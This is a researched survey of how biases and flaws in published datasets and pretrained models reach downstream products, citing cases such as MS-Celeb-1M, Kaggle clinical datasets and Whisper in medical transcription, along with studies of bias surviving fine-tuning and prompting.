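The makers of MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC withdrew the datasets in April 2019, after an investigation criticised how they had collected the images and what others were doing with them, but researchers kept using them. In a sample of about a fifth of the citing papers, Peng and colleagues counted 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives in papers published in 2020, and 73 of DukeMTMC or its derivatives. If the sample is typical, the totals were about 270 and 365.

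Most of this use was through derivatives. Five datasets containing MS-Celeb-1M images remained available, as did 20 repositories with models trained on them, and two public archives still held the original. The datasets' creators had also never clearly told people to stop using them. Microsoft said it removed MS-Celeb-1M because "the research challenge is over". One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised for breaching research ethics rules, but not through any official channel. The official copies of both licences disappeared along with the data, so later users could not easily check the terms.

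In *Caring for Datasets*, Luccioni, Corry and colleagues (2022) also documented several datasets that kept circulating after their makers withdrew them. They propose a standard procedure for withdrawal, with a timeline, a way to appeal and checks at publication. They also propose a central archive that would record changes and withdrawals.

By 2019 the copies and trained models already existed, so the original releases could still have made a large difference even though these retractions failed. The failure suggests that a laboratory has most of its control before publication.

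### Stroke and diabetes models built on data of unknown origin

The strongest recent evidence of published datasets moving towards use on patients involves records that may not describe real people. In *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, Gibson, White and colleagues (2026) examined two datasets, one on stroke and one on diabetes, from Kaggle, a Google-owned site for sharing and analysing data. They checked both against the nine items on data origin in TRIPOD+AI, a reporting checklist for models that predict patients' health. Both scored 0 out of 9, according to QUT (2026), the Australian university where Gibson is a doctoral student. Neither dataset came with any information about when, where, why or how the records were collected. Both also contained thousands of duplicated patients and very few missing values, which would be odd in real hospital data, according to Retraction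 Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes*.

Gibson and colleagues then found 125 studies, all peer-reviewed, that had built prediction models on the two datasets. They found evidence that three of the models had been used in clinical practice. A medical device patent cited one model, and 86 review articles cited the models. The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets* adds that researchers had built another 11 models into computer or phone tools, and that two of these, both stroke risk calculators, were still online. About two-thirds of the stroke articles and 80% of the diabetes articles made practical recommendations.

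The evidence of clinical use is limited. Retraction Watch, working from an earlier version of the study, describes one article stating that a hospital in Indonesia would use the model, another claiming that its model had successfully diagnosed a stroke, and a third in which the modellers wrote that they were deploying theirs in a local heart clinic. All three are the modellers' own statements, and the Indonesian one concerns future use. The patent belongs to the California Institute of Technology and the University of Southern California, but a citation in a patent doesn't show that anyone has sold the device.

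The trace provides stronger evidence of how the data gained respectability. The dataset came without a stated origin, but several articles gave it one. Two referred to clinics in Bangladesh, another to "prestigious healthcare organizations", and another to records from the consultancy McKinsey. When Gibson and his supervisor Adrian Barnett questioned one paper, which the journal later retracted, an author replied by listing 25 others that had used the same dataset. Review articles then carry the results further from their source. *The most efficient machine learning algorithms in stroke prediction*, for example, includes ten papers that rely on data from Kaggle. A doctor who reads such a review sees a comparison of algorithms and would have to check each study to learn where its patients came from.

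Kaggle responded that the two datasets broke none of its rules and that such data were meant for benchmarking and development, not for medical decisions. By July 2026, journals had retracted seven of the articles.

Gibson and colleagues showed that people adopt unreliable data, sometimes close to the point of care. They did not measure harm to patients or demographic bias, and it's hard to see how they could have measured bias, since nobody knows whom the records describe. The proportions adopted were small, at 3 of 125 models (2.4%), or 11% with the 11 tools included. Both figures are minimums, since a clinic can use a model without anything being published about it.

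One dataset with a known demographic skew is widely used in diabetes research. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* cites a figure that 71% of diabetes prediction studies between 2018 and 2023 used the same 768 records, which describe Pima women in Arizona in the late 1980s. The article also cites evidence that models built on such narrow groups do worse on other populations, losing 0.06 to 0.11 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients by risk. A drop of that size would matter a great deal in a clinic, but the dataset's popularity among researchers doesn't establish that clinics use models built on it.

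### The autism photographs

A dataset of children's faces was widely used in research, but it is not known to have been used in any deployed product. In 2019 a retired engineer downloaded more than 2,900 photographs from websites about autism and uploaded them to Kaggle, half labelled autistic and half not, to train programs to detect autism from a face. Nobody had confirmed the children's diagnoses, and specialists told The Transmitter (*Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications*) that facial features cannot be used to diagnose autism. Kaggle had removed the dataset by May 2022 for breaking its terms of service. Its creator then put the files on Google Drive, and two apparent copies uploaded by other users stayed on Kaggle until The Transmitter asked about them in late 2025.

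The Transmitter found at least 90 publications that cite a version of the dataset, and Springer Nature had begun retracting the 38 it had published. Dominy later wrote in *Data Governance Lessons From an Unvalidated Dataset* that more than 90 papers had incorporated the data, but The Transmitter had counted citations, and some papers may have cited the dataset without using it. Dominy calls the impact "ultimately contained". Neither The Transmitter nor Dominy mentions a clinic, school or company that used any of the resulting models. The children whose photographs were taken without their families' consent have a grievance whether or not any model was deployed.

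### How often software reuses published models

Case studies show that research datasets and models can reach products, and several groups have searched code and apps in bulk to measure how often this happens. *A Large-Scale Study of Model Integration in ML-Enabled Software Systems* (2024) examined 2,928 open-source systems that use machine learning and found that 1,209 (41%) load pretrained models from public hubs. In 809 systems (28% of the total), the code that loads them is outside the test and demonstration folders.

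The largest hub is Hugging Face, a platform where anyone can publish models and datasets. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) searched GitHub for the names of 9,112 of its popular models, then analysed the structure of each program to check that it ran the model and didn't just mention it in a comment. The study confirmed that 6,999 models were in use across 136,375 repositories.

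A year later Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the Label*, added the datasets and traced 232,270 chains from dataset to model to application. The chains covered 24,076 applications, each appearing in about ten chains on average. ImageNet-1K, the most widely used version of ImageNet, leads to 243 models and through them to 1,709 applications. The Pile, a large collection of text, leads to 2,139 applications. A single small language model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, appears in 1,656 applications and has 21 declared training datasets, so a programmer who installs it may take on flaws from any of them.

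These are the best available figures on how widely particular datasets are used, but the search doesn't distinguish between a GitHub repository that is a student's exercise and one that is a company's main product. The figures also show only that a dataset was used somewhere in an application's development, not whether the application inherited any bias from it.

Records of which datasets and models were used to build other models are also far from complete. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that, of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face, only 7.1% have declared training datasets and 29.6% have a declared base model. Models with declared origins may be better or worse than the rest.

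Recorded model lineages can be long. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) drew family trees for the models on the platform. One tree begins with a language model from IBM's Granite series. Other developers made 18 models directly from it. Five were fine-tuned versions, and the rest were compressed copies that need less memory. Only two of the 18 had descendants, but the family grew to 147 models over five generations. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) draws on records of 3.02 million such parent–child links across the platform.

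Warnings often get lost as models are passed down these trees. Laufer and colleagues found that documentation tends to get shorter from parent to child and relies more on templates and automatically generated text. Licence restrictions, which may forbid uses such as surveillance or medical decision-making, get lost too. StarCoder, a model that writes code, has a licence that rules out certain uses, but Jewitt and colleagues report in their 2026 study that 314 of the 321 applications that use it and declare a licence dropped those terms. A laboratory that relies on its licence to prevent harmful uses assumes that people several steps away will read it, but most of them never see it.

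Researchers can study the models in finished products by extracting them from phone apps. *Smart at what cost?* (2021) compared the model files from popular apps and found that only 318, or 19.1%, were unique. Many of the rest were standard models that developers had not customised. Another 4.2% differed from one another in no more than three layers, the successive stages of calculation in a network, which suggests that someone had fine-tuned a small part of an existing model. *Automation Slicing and Testing for in-App Deep Learning Models* (2022) similarly found that about 15,000 apps contained 3,845 models, of which 800 were unique. Developers clearly reuse models often, but these counts don't establish that what they reuse came from research.

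### Private data and unused papers

Many of the shared models in phone apps came from companies' private frameworks. In the 2022 count, the vendors Volcengine and SenseTime supplied about three-quarters of the models on private frameworks. Around 80% of the models on these frameworks detected features of the face or body, the uses for which biased photographs are the greatest worry. If such a model works badly on dark-skinned faces, the cause may be the vendor's own data rather than a public dataset.

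The same holds for the largest AI products. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, cite earlier research finding that closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, accounted for 80% of usage and 95% of revenue. A company that sells access to such a model may have trained it mostly on data it gathered or bought.

Private systems can still depend on published data. Books3, for example, was a freely circulating dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library. According to Jewitt and colleagues, the models trained on it include Meta's LLaMA, BloombergGPT and Anthropic's Claude. The developers of a private face-detection toolkit could likewise have started with a public dataset, and outsiders usually can't tell whether they did.

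Most research models never reach a product. *A systematic review of machine learning models for predicting outcomes of stroke* found that none of the studies it covered had released their models in a form that others could use or evaluate. DukeMTMC was popular with researchers, but Peng and colleagues found no clear evidence of commercial use. A typical biased dataset probably injures nobody through a product, because no product uses it. The exceptions are mostly a few artefacts, such as ImageNet, that thousands of developers use, so the harm from a typical dataset is a poor guide to the overall danger. A laboratory that releases a likely standard for its field therefore bears far more responsibility than one whose dataset few others will use.

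### Who publishes the models

The word "research" suggests a university, but for pretrained models this is mostly out of date. Longpre and colleagues analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. They recorded who had published the models, with these results:

| Publisher | Share of downloads up to 2022 | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 69.2% | 37.0% |
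| Universities | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| Non-profit organisations | 4.7% | 5.4% |
| Online communities | 0.0% | 9.6% |
| Individual users | 16.5% | 38.7% |

Companies' share has nearly halved, but individuals and online groups took it over, not universities. Much of what these newcomers publish is adapted from a company's model. Three groups that specialise in repackaging models for easier use accounted for more than 22% of downloads in the latest year. The model with the most direct descendants on the platform in the family-tree study was FLUX.1-dev, an image generator from the company Black Forest Labs. (Downloads are a rough guide to use. One popular program automatically fetches an old Meta model every time its developers test their code, and hardly anyone uses that model for anything else.)

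A company that publishes a model often employs both researchers who publish and engineers who deploy, the two groups contrasted in the argument between LeCun and his critics. It often also has a legal department and some idea of who its customers are, and it can afford more testing than a university group. But these companies are becoming less open about their data. Models with disclosed and available training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads up to 2022 and about 39% in 2025.

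### Whisper in the consulting room

OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper is an unusually visible example of a model moving from a company laboratory into medical care. OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the web and released it in 2022 for anyone to download. In 2024, Garance Burke and Hilke Schellmann reported for the Associated Press that the company Nabla had fine-tuned Whisper on medical language and built it into a tool that transcribes and summarises consultations. More than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems were using the tool, including Children's Hospital Los Angeles. OpenAI had warned against using Whisper in "high-risk domains".

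*Careless Whisper* (2024), by Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, also measured a disparity directly in the original model. The researchers ran 13,140 short segments of recorded speech through Whisper. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder, often caused by a stroke, that makes it hard to find or form words. Whisper inserted whole phrases that nobody had spoken into its transcripts of 1.7% of the segments from people with aphasia and 1.2% of those from the comparison group. This was more common when a recording contained long silences, which are typical of aphasic speech. Nearly four in ten of the invented phrases were harmful in themselves, for instance because they added violence or made false claims about someone. The researchers found no comparable inventions from Google's rival service, so using another service instead of Whisper would not necessarily have led to the same fault.

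The evidence in this case is therefore more complete than for the face datasets or the Kaggle records, because it includes a published model, a measured disparity and a large deployment in medicine. But Koenecke and colleagues tested Whisper as OpenAI released it, and on research interviews. Nabla's version had received further training, which may have reduced the problem, left it unchanged or made it worse. Checking would require comparing the tool's transcripts with what patients said, but the Associated Press found that Nabla deletes the recordings.

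## Whether bias survives fine-tuning

Outsiders can't check how Nabla's further training affected Whisper's invented phrases, but researchers have compared other models before and after fine-tuning. Some found that upstream bias survives even when the new data are balanced, while others found that it makes almost no difference to the finished system. Much depends on whether the new data contain anything that could correct the bias, which helps reconcile these results.

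### How training can leave a bias untouched

A linear classifier multiplies each feature of an input by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, use this simple kind of model to show how a bias can outlast fine-tuning. Let x be the list of features, w the list of weights and y the right answer, either 0 or 1. For each training example, the standard method subtracts from the weights a small multiple of

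(σ(w·x) − y) × x,

where w·x is the weighted total and σ is the function that squeezes it into a probability. The part in brackets is a single number, the size of the error. Each update is therefore a multiple of the input itself, and all the updates together add up to some combination of the new inputs. Mathematicians call the set of all such combinations the span of the inputs. If a direction lies at right angles to every new input, no update can move the weights along it. When there are fewer examples than features, at least one such direction always exists.

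Suppose that a hiring tool uses two features, relevant experience and membership of a men's sports club, and that pretraining has left it with the weights (1, 0.8). A firm fine-tunes it on past applicants, none of whom belonged to such a club, so every new input has the form (experience, 0). Take an applicant with experience 2 whom the firm rejected, so that x is (2, 0) and y is 0. The weighted total is 2, σ(2) is 0.88, and the update is a multiple of 0.88 × (2, 0), or (1.76, 0). With a step size of 0.5, the new weights are

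(1, 0.8) − 0.5 × (1.76, 0) = (0.12, 0.8).

The weight on experience has changed a great deal, but the weight on the club is still 0.8 and would stay there after a million such applicants. If the firm then uses the tool to score two people with experience 1, the one outside the club gets about 53% and the club member about 71%. Testing the tool on the firm's own records would not reveal this gap, because they contain no club members either.

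New data that include members and non-members who do equally well can fix this, because the updates then reach the weight on the club and push it towards zero. Weight decay, a setting developers often use, would also slowly shrink the 0.8, since it pulls every weight slightly towards zero. But a real network has many layers, and a change to an early layer alters everything the later layers receive, so the linear result doesn't strictly apply.

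### Planted and natural biases in image models

Salman and colleagues tested whether a bias survives fine-tuning in real networks by introducing one themselves. They added a yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet and trained a network on the result. They then fine-tuned it on other image sets, none of which contained the square, and counted how often adding the square to a correctly classified picture made the answer wrong. In one version they retrained only the last layer, and in the other they let all the weights change, which is full fine-tuning. The square still caused errors in both versions, though fewer after full fine-tuning. These results come from ResNet-18, a small network, and other designs were less affected by the square after full fine-tuning.

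The amount of planted bias made little difference to the fine-tuned network. Squares on a small fraction of the images were enough to bias it, and adding more made only the original network more sensitive to them. So a laboratory that removes half of the skewed images from a dataset can't assume that it has halved the bias others will inherit. When the researchers spread the square evenly over the new training images, so that it predicted nothing, full fine-tuning removed the bias, as the linear example suggests it should. Retraining only the last layer did not remove all of it.

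A social bias proved harder to remove. From CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the researchers drew 5,000 young faces, 80% of them women, and 5,000 old faces, 80% of them men. A network trained to tell young from old relied partly on gender. They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 other portraits in which age was unrelated to gender, using women only, 80% women, or equal numbers of women and men. In every case, and with both ways of fine-tuning, the network stayed more sensitive to gender than one first trained on balanced data. The women-only result is unsurprising, because a network can't learn from pictures of women that men are often young. The result with equal numbers is more worrying, because a developer with such data would have had good reason to think the problem was solved.

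In their last experiment, the researchers tested biases that were already in ImageNet rather than ones they had planted. ImageNet has a class for chain-link fences, and networks trained on it tend to classify pictures with a chain-like pattern as fences. The researchers fine-tuned such a network on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes, none of them fences. When they drew the pattern over the test pictures, the network's predictions shifted heavily towards one class. A network trained only on CIFAR-10 was unaffected. Yellow circles, which ImageNet networks associate with tennis balls, had a similar effect. The fence bias itself wrongs nobody, but many applications build on ImageNet, and few of their developers would think to test for a pattern missing from their own data.

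Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, measured how much new data it takes to overwrite a bias. As an extreme case, they trained a network to tell men from women, then fine-tuned all its weights to recognise 11 attributes in CelebA portraits, such as earrings or bags under the eyes, using 1,024 pictures for each. For comparison, they used networks that had first learned to recognise hats, fringes or chubby faces. They measured bias as the gap between women and men in the false positive rate, the rate at which a network reports an attribute that isn't there. The gender-trained network was more biased than the others on only four of the 11 attributes.

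Bias was more likely to carry over when the attribute was strongly tied to one gender in the new data, and when the attribute was harder to see than gender. With enough new images, the choice of starting network stopped making a difference. This took about 512 images for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes. A clinic with a few hundred labelled images is therefore more exposed to bias from a pretrained model than a large company is, and it also needs such a model more, because it can't train a good one from scratch.

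Wang and Russakovsky then tried to correct the bias by changing the fine-tuning data. In one test, women made up 20% of the people with bags under their eyes, and a popular pretrained model called MoCo had a false positive rate 46 percentage points lower for women than for men. When the researchers raised the women's share to 30%, the gap fell to 27 points with no loss of accuracy. At 40%, it fell to 5 points with a small loss of accuracy. Giving extra weight to the women already in the data, which requires no new data, helped less, leaving a gap of 17 points at the 40% setting.

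A similar change helped with household objects from poorer parts of the world. The researchers fine-tuned networks on just 128 pictures, 10% of them from Dollar Street, a geographically diverse collection, and tested them on Dollar Street objects. A network pretrained on ImageNet had the right answer among its top five guesses 8.4% of the time, compared with 13.1% for one pretrained on more diverse photographs. When the researchers doubled the Dollar Street share by swapping in about 13 more pictures, the ImageNet network reached 21.7%. The network with more diverse pretraining might also have improved with those pictures, but anyone limited to the ImageNet network could improve it with only a few new pictures.

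Wang and Russakovsky suggest that bias survived balanced data in the earlier work because Salman and colleagues had frozen layers. That explanation fits the yellow square result but not the CelebA portraits, where gender bias survived full fine-tuning on 10,000 balanced pictures. The CelebA bias may have survived because the network had already learned to use gender as a clue in the same task it was later fine-tuned for. MoCo, a general-purpose model, had never learned to detect bags under the eyes, so it had no such shortcut to unlearn.

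### The bias transfer hypothesis in text

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) ran an unusually direct test of the "bias transfer hypothesis", their name for the idea that stereotypes in a pretrained language model carry over into its behaviour after fine-tuning and cause harm there. They used RoBERTa, a 2019 model with 125 million weights, which is tiny by current standards.

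One task was to identify a person's occupation from an online biography. The dataset held more than 400,000 biographies in 28 occupations, without their pronouns, so that the model couldn't simply rely on "he" or "she". For each occupation, the researchers compared two true positive rates, the shares of its members whom the model classified correctly. For surgeons, the comparison is

ratio = (share of she/her surgeons classified as surgeons) / (share of he/him surgeons classified as surgeons).

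A ratio below 1 means that a recruiter using this tool to find surgeons would miss a larger share of the women than of the men. The other task was to flag toxic comments, with just under 130,000 examples from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The researchers measured how often the model flagged harmless comments that mentioned any of 50 identity terms, such as "gay" or "Muslim".

They also measured bias in RoBERTa before fine-tuning. For occupations, they compared the probabilities the model gave to "he" and "she" in sentences such as "She is a surgeon". For identities, they had it complete sentences about, say, a gay friend, and scored how negative the words it suggested were. Then, before fine-tuning the model, they added random noise to its representations of words, applied a debiasing algorithm at a range of strengths, or replaced all its weights with random ones, erasing the pretraining.

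In the occupation task, these changes hardly affected the bias. However strongly the researchers debiased the model, it was 1.3 times as likely to classify a surgeon correctly if the biography used "he" rather than "she". The gender gaps across all 28 occupations before and after each change had a correlation of 0.96 for the strongest debiasing and 0.93 for the model with no pretraining, where 1 would mean an identical pattern. So in this task, withholding RoBERTa would have given employers a less accurate classifier (80.4% rather than 86.3%) and left female surgeons at much the same disadvantage.

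The toxicity results were less clear. Without pretraining, the typical bias shrank a little, but the largest biases, such as the one against comments containing the word "gay", did not. Accuracy also dropped from 94.3% to 67.4%. A classifier that inaccurate would not be deployed, so the comparison is of limited use.

Upstream and downstream bias were still correlated in the unaltered model, at 0.43 for occupations and 0.59 for identities. Steed and colleagues attribute this mainly to a common cause, since the text RoBERTa learned from and the text in the task data come from the same society. To separate the two influences on the occupation task, they fitted the equation

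log(ratio) = β₀ + β₁ × (upstream bias) + β₂ × (share of she/her biographies in the task data) + adjustments,

where the adjustments allow for differences between versions of the model and between test sentences. They estimated β₂ at 0.633. If the share of she/her biographies in an occupation is ten percentage points higher, the log is 0.063 higher, which makes the ratio 6.5% higher. They estimated β₁ at −0.018, which means that removing as much upstream bias as the debiasing algorithm removed for nurses goes with a change of only 0.5%. Upstream bias counted for more in the toxicity task. There a typical difference in upstream bias between identities went with 3.7% more false alarms, and a ten-point rise in the share of an identity's mentions that were toxic went with 6.3% more.

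Steed and colleagues also tried balancing the task data, which these figures seem to support. They removed biographies until each occupation had as many with "she" as with "he". This barely helped, and the gaps before and after balancing had a correlation of 0.94. A regression shows only what varies together. People may also write about women differently in occupations with few women, and removing some of the men's biographies doesn't change how the women's were written.

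They had no more success when they removed every mention of the identity terms from the toxicity data. The pretrained model's pattern of false alarms hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.93. It flagged the word "gay" as toxic even on its own. The researchers suspect that RoBERTa learned this from web pages where people use the word as an insult. The linear example leads us to expect this result. Once the word is gone from the task data, the new training doesn't change the model's existing association with it, and the developer has also removed the harmless comments that might have corrected it.

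The pattern disappeared only when the model had no pretraining and the data had no mentions (a correlation of 0.09). Pretraining alone could therefore produce the bias, and the task data alone could produce much of it. An experiment that removes only the upstream source will find little change, but that doesn't show that the upstream source was harmless.

Baksi, Singh and Joshi of the bank Wells Fargo repeated the experiments with BERT, an older relative of RoBERTa, in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024). Altering the model beforehand again made little difference, and equalising the pronouns did little either. But when they removed from the biographies the 75 words that BERT represents as closest to "he" or "she", the pretrained model's gap shrank for every occupation. Gendered wording evidently mattered more than the number of men and women, since a word like "mother" reveals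 the subject's gender without any pronoun. The abstract says that even slight changes to the task data significantly affect bias, which is true of removing these words but not of the rebalancing.

Rebalancing worked much better on the images in Wang and Russakovsky's study than on biographies. The reason is unclear, but it may be that gender affects what a biography says about someone's career more than it affects how bags under the eyes look.

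### Debiasing a model before others adapt it

Editing a model before release does little, but Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found a kind of upstream debiasing that partly survives fine-tuning. They debiased RoBERTa through training instead of editing its representations of words directly. The training task was similar to the later one, such as detecting hate speech, and they penalised the model for relying on words that name a group. They then discarded the final layer and fine-tuned the rest on new data with no further debiasing.

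Their hate-speech data came from the social network Gab and the white supremacist forum Stormfront. They tested the results on about 77,000 sentences built from templates. Each figure below is the sum of the gaps between each group's false positive rate and the overall rate, so lower is better.

| Upstream data → task data | No upstream training | Upstream training without debiasing | Upstream training with debiasing | Debiasing on the task itself |
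|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of Gab → other half of Gab | 21.5 | 17.7 | 10.0 | 4.8 |
| Stormfront → Gab | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 | 4.2 |
| Gab → Stormfront | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 3.8 |

Upstream debiasing clearly helped when all the data came from Gab. When the data came from different forums, most of the improvement came from the extra training, which reduced the differences even without debiasing. Debiasing contributed 1.8 of the 7.8 points gained on Gab and 1.4 of the 4.6 gained on Stormfront, and results varied between training runs by about as much as debiasing contributed. This seriously limits the method, because a laboratory releasing a general model doesn't know which forum, hospital or employer will supply the task data.

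Upstream training can also increase bias. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned one model to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Its accuracy score was 8.0 points higher on sentences that fit gender stereotypes than on sentences that defy them. When they trained the model on the occupation biographies before fine-tuning, this gap grew to 10.5 points, or 9.3 with debiasing during that earlier training. They also froze the debiased layers, which should preserve the benefit of debiasing. This reduced bias in one of three cases and increased it in the other two, perhaps because a network that can change so little relies on crude clues.

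In the hate-speech tests, debiasing the model on the task itself worked far better than debiasing it upstream. But this requires deployers to know which groups their system may treat unfairly, and often to hold personal data about members of those groups. Jin and colleagues recommend the upstream method mainly for deployers who can't meet these requirements.

### Whether the upstream tests measure the right thing

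A study that correlates upstream bias with downstream bias needs a valid upstream test, and researchers disagree about whether these tests work. According to Steed and colleagues, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues (2021) found no reliable correlation between intrinsic and extrinsic bias in an older kind of word representation, and concluded that some of the intrinsic measures were unsuitable. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023) note in *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?* that Cao and colleagues (2022) also found no correlation between the two kinds of measure. A missing correlation can mean that the bias did not transfer, or that the upstream test failed to detect the bias that did. The comparison with a RoBERTa that had no pretraining avoids this problem because it needs no upstream test.

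Ladhak and colleagues studied models that summarise articles, using an upstream test that closely matched the downstream error, and found a strong relation between the two. They took the opening paragraphs of more than 9,000 Wikipedia biographies, each stating the person's nationality, and replaced the person's name with one typical of another country. One paragraph described Antoine Richard, a French sprinter. When they changed only the name, to Naoki Tsukahara, a fine-tuned BART model wrote that the athlete "was born in Tokyo, Japan".

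BART made this kind of mistake in 27.1% of summaries when the new name was Asian, 13.1% when it was European, 3.7% when it was African and 2.8% when it came from the Americas. To test the model before fine-tuning, the researchers had it complete the sentence "[Name] is a citizen of" and recorded how often it answered with the name's country of origin. The countries it guessed most reliably were also the ones it wrongly inserted most often after fine-tuning, with a correlation of about 0.8. When they fine-tuned BART on two other sets of news summaries, it made far fewer mistakes, but the correlation rose to 0.91 and 0.94.

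Two ways of adapting BART reduced its overall error rate, but Asian names still had by far the highest rate with both. Training a small set of added weights, known as an adapter, cut the overall rate from 12.9% to 6.7% with little loss of quality. Retraining only the last layer cut it to 4.6%, but that model wrote worse summaries and copied more from the article. PEGASUS, which copies long stretches of the original text, made few such mistakes, but it also made the most with Asian names.

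A biography classifier has to choose from a fixed list, and fine-tuning gives it thousands of examples of each choice. A summariser can write anything, including facts it learned in pretraining, and this difference probably matters. Fine-tuning on ordinary news articles is also unlikely to remove the link between names and countries, since most people called Naoki in the news probably are Japanese. However, Ladhak and colleagues did not test whether changing the pretraining would change the mistakes, so their evidence for its influence is a correlation across 15 nationalities.

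### Tests from 2025

The experiments so far used models older than the current generation of AI systems. In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) tested a newer setup. CLIP is a type of model that matches pictures with text, and developers often use it to let a language model process images. The researchers chose ten CLIP models with similar accuracy but different levels of bias, connected each to the same language model, Phi-3, and trained only the small network that joins the two. The finished systems answered questions about pictures and wrote captions for them.

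They then compared upstream and downstream bias in 28 ways, using different measures of bias and different groups. None of the correlations was statistically significant. The strongest was 0.61, and most were weak. When a CLIP model worked better on pictures of lighter-skinned people, the system built on it didn't reliably do the same. The upstream measurements were also unstable. The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias over a whole set of photographs had the highest bias on those that showed guitars.

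This is weak evidence that bias does not transfer. With only ten models, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant, so the study would usually miss a true correlation of 0.5. Comparing models also can't detect a bias that all of them share. If all ten CLIP models were worse at describing darker-skinned people by the same amount, and all of that bias transferred, the correlation would be zero.

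Ramos and colleagues attribute their result to the joining network, which learns to translate each CLIP model's output into a form that Phi-3 can use and so makes the ten systems more alike. The average similarity between the models' representations of the same pictures rose from 0.940 before training to 0.994 afterwards. If they are right, CLIP's own biases may matter less in such systems. But Phi-3 is also a pretrained model, and any bias in it would affect all ten systems. The study did not test for that.

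Das, Guha and Semaan (2025), in *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?*, varied both the pretrained model and the task data. They fine-tuned two models, mBERT, which covers 104 languages, and BanglaBERT, which specialises in Bengali, on each of the 19 datasets they could find for Bengali sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is positive or negative). They then tested the 38 classifiers on sentences that differed only in the gender, religion or nationality they suggested. Bengali speakers in Bangladesh and India, for example, commonly use different words for water, and one classifier gave the sentence "Water is an important element of the environment" a score of 0.98 out of 1 with the Bangladeshi word and 0.11 with the Indian one.

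Of the 38 classifiers, 23 scored sentences about men more favourably and nine favoured sentences about women. The direction often depended on the combination of model and data. For two of the datasets, the classifier built on mBERT favoured women and the one built on BanglaBERT favoured men. Other datasets gave the same result with either model. BanglaBERT led to fewer consistently biased classifiers, which suggests that the choice of pretrained model still matters after fine-tuning.

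The study has its own weaknesses. Das and colleagues fine-tuned each combination only once, so some of the reversals could be due to chance. Both models belong to the BERT family, which is older than most AI systems now in use. The researchers found no link between a classifier's bias and the gender, religion or nationality of the dataset's makers, but they had this information for only 12 datasets, and most of the makers were Muslim men from Bangladesh.

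If the reversals are real, the same model can favour women after fine-tuning on one dataset and men after fine-tuning on another, so no fixed figure, such as the 40% in the earlier calculation, can describe how much bias survives adaptation. A laboratory can measure its model's bias before release and warn people about it, but only a test of the fine-tuned model will show which group fares worse. Fine-tuning does at least give developers a chance to correct the model with new data. When they use CLIP without retraining it, its biases do affect the results, according to work by Ghate and colleagues that Ramos and colleagues cite.

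## Whether bias survives prompting and post-training

Many deployers never fine-tune their model. An employer can send each job application to a commercial chatbot with a page of instructions, and customers of a closed model often have no other option. Bias from pretraining can then affect applicants unless the developer's post-training or the employer's prompt corrects it.

A prompt can change a model's behaviour because every word of the input affects what the network computes next. An instruction to ignore gender might weaken the link between "nurse" and "she" while the model writes its answer, but the link stays in the weights and is still there when the next customer uses the model.

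### Two studies at Apple

In *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (2024), Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues at Apple tested how much of a model's bias remains under prompting. They used four open models: Llama 3 in two sizes (8 and 70 billion weights), Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B. The test set had 3,160 sentences, each containing two occupations and a pronoun, such as "The doctor asked the nurse how her day was." In half of the sentences, the pronoun could grammatically refer to either person.

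The researchers first had each model continue a text, which is the task it learned in pretraining. They then put the same sentences to it as multiple-choice questions, with "Unknown" as a third option, sometimes after three worked examples. They used the same measure of bias each time, whereas most earlier studies had used one measure upstream and another downstream. For each occupation,

selection bias = (how often the model picks it when the pronoun is male) − (how often it picks it when the pronoun is female).

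If a model picks the nurse for 30% of the "he" sentences and 80% of the "she" sentences, its selection bias for nurses is −50 points. A model's mean bias is the average of its selection biases for 40 occupations, ignoring the minus signs.

In all four models, bias in plain continuation and bias under prompting had a correlation of at least 0.94 across occupations. Asking for fairness reduced the bias only slightly. Prompting Llama 3 8B to promote gender equality lowered its mean bias from 27.8% to 25.8%, and the correlation was still 0.96.

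The team's larger study, *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025), added questions about other groups. In one, a well-dressed friend and a casually dressed friend come to a party, and the model is asked which of them is a rude guest. The correlations were at least 0.98 for age, 0.69 for religion and 0.42 for nationality. The team concluded that deployers who rely on prompting need fairer pretrained models, and that it is dangerous to assume from the fine-tuning results that upstream bias doesn't matter.

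### What the correlations leave out

The models in the 2024 study had already been through instruction tuning, the part of post-training in which a model learns to follow requests. Both measurements therefore came from the same weights, used for two different tasks. The high correlation shows that prompting leaves the pattern of a model's stereotypes largely unchanged, but not that the stereotypes came from pretraining.

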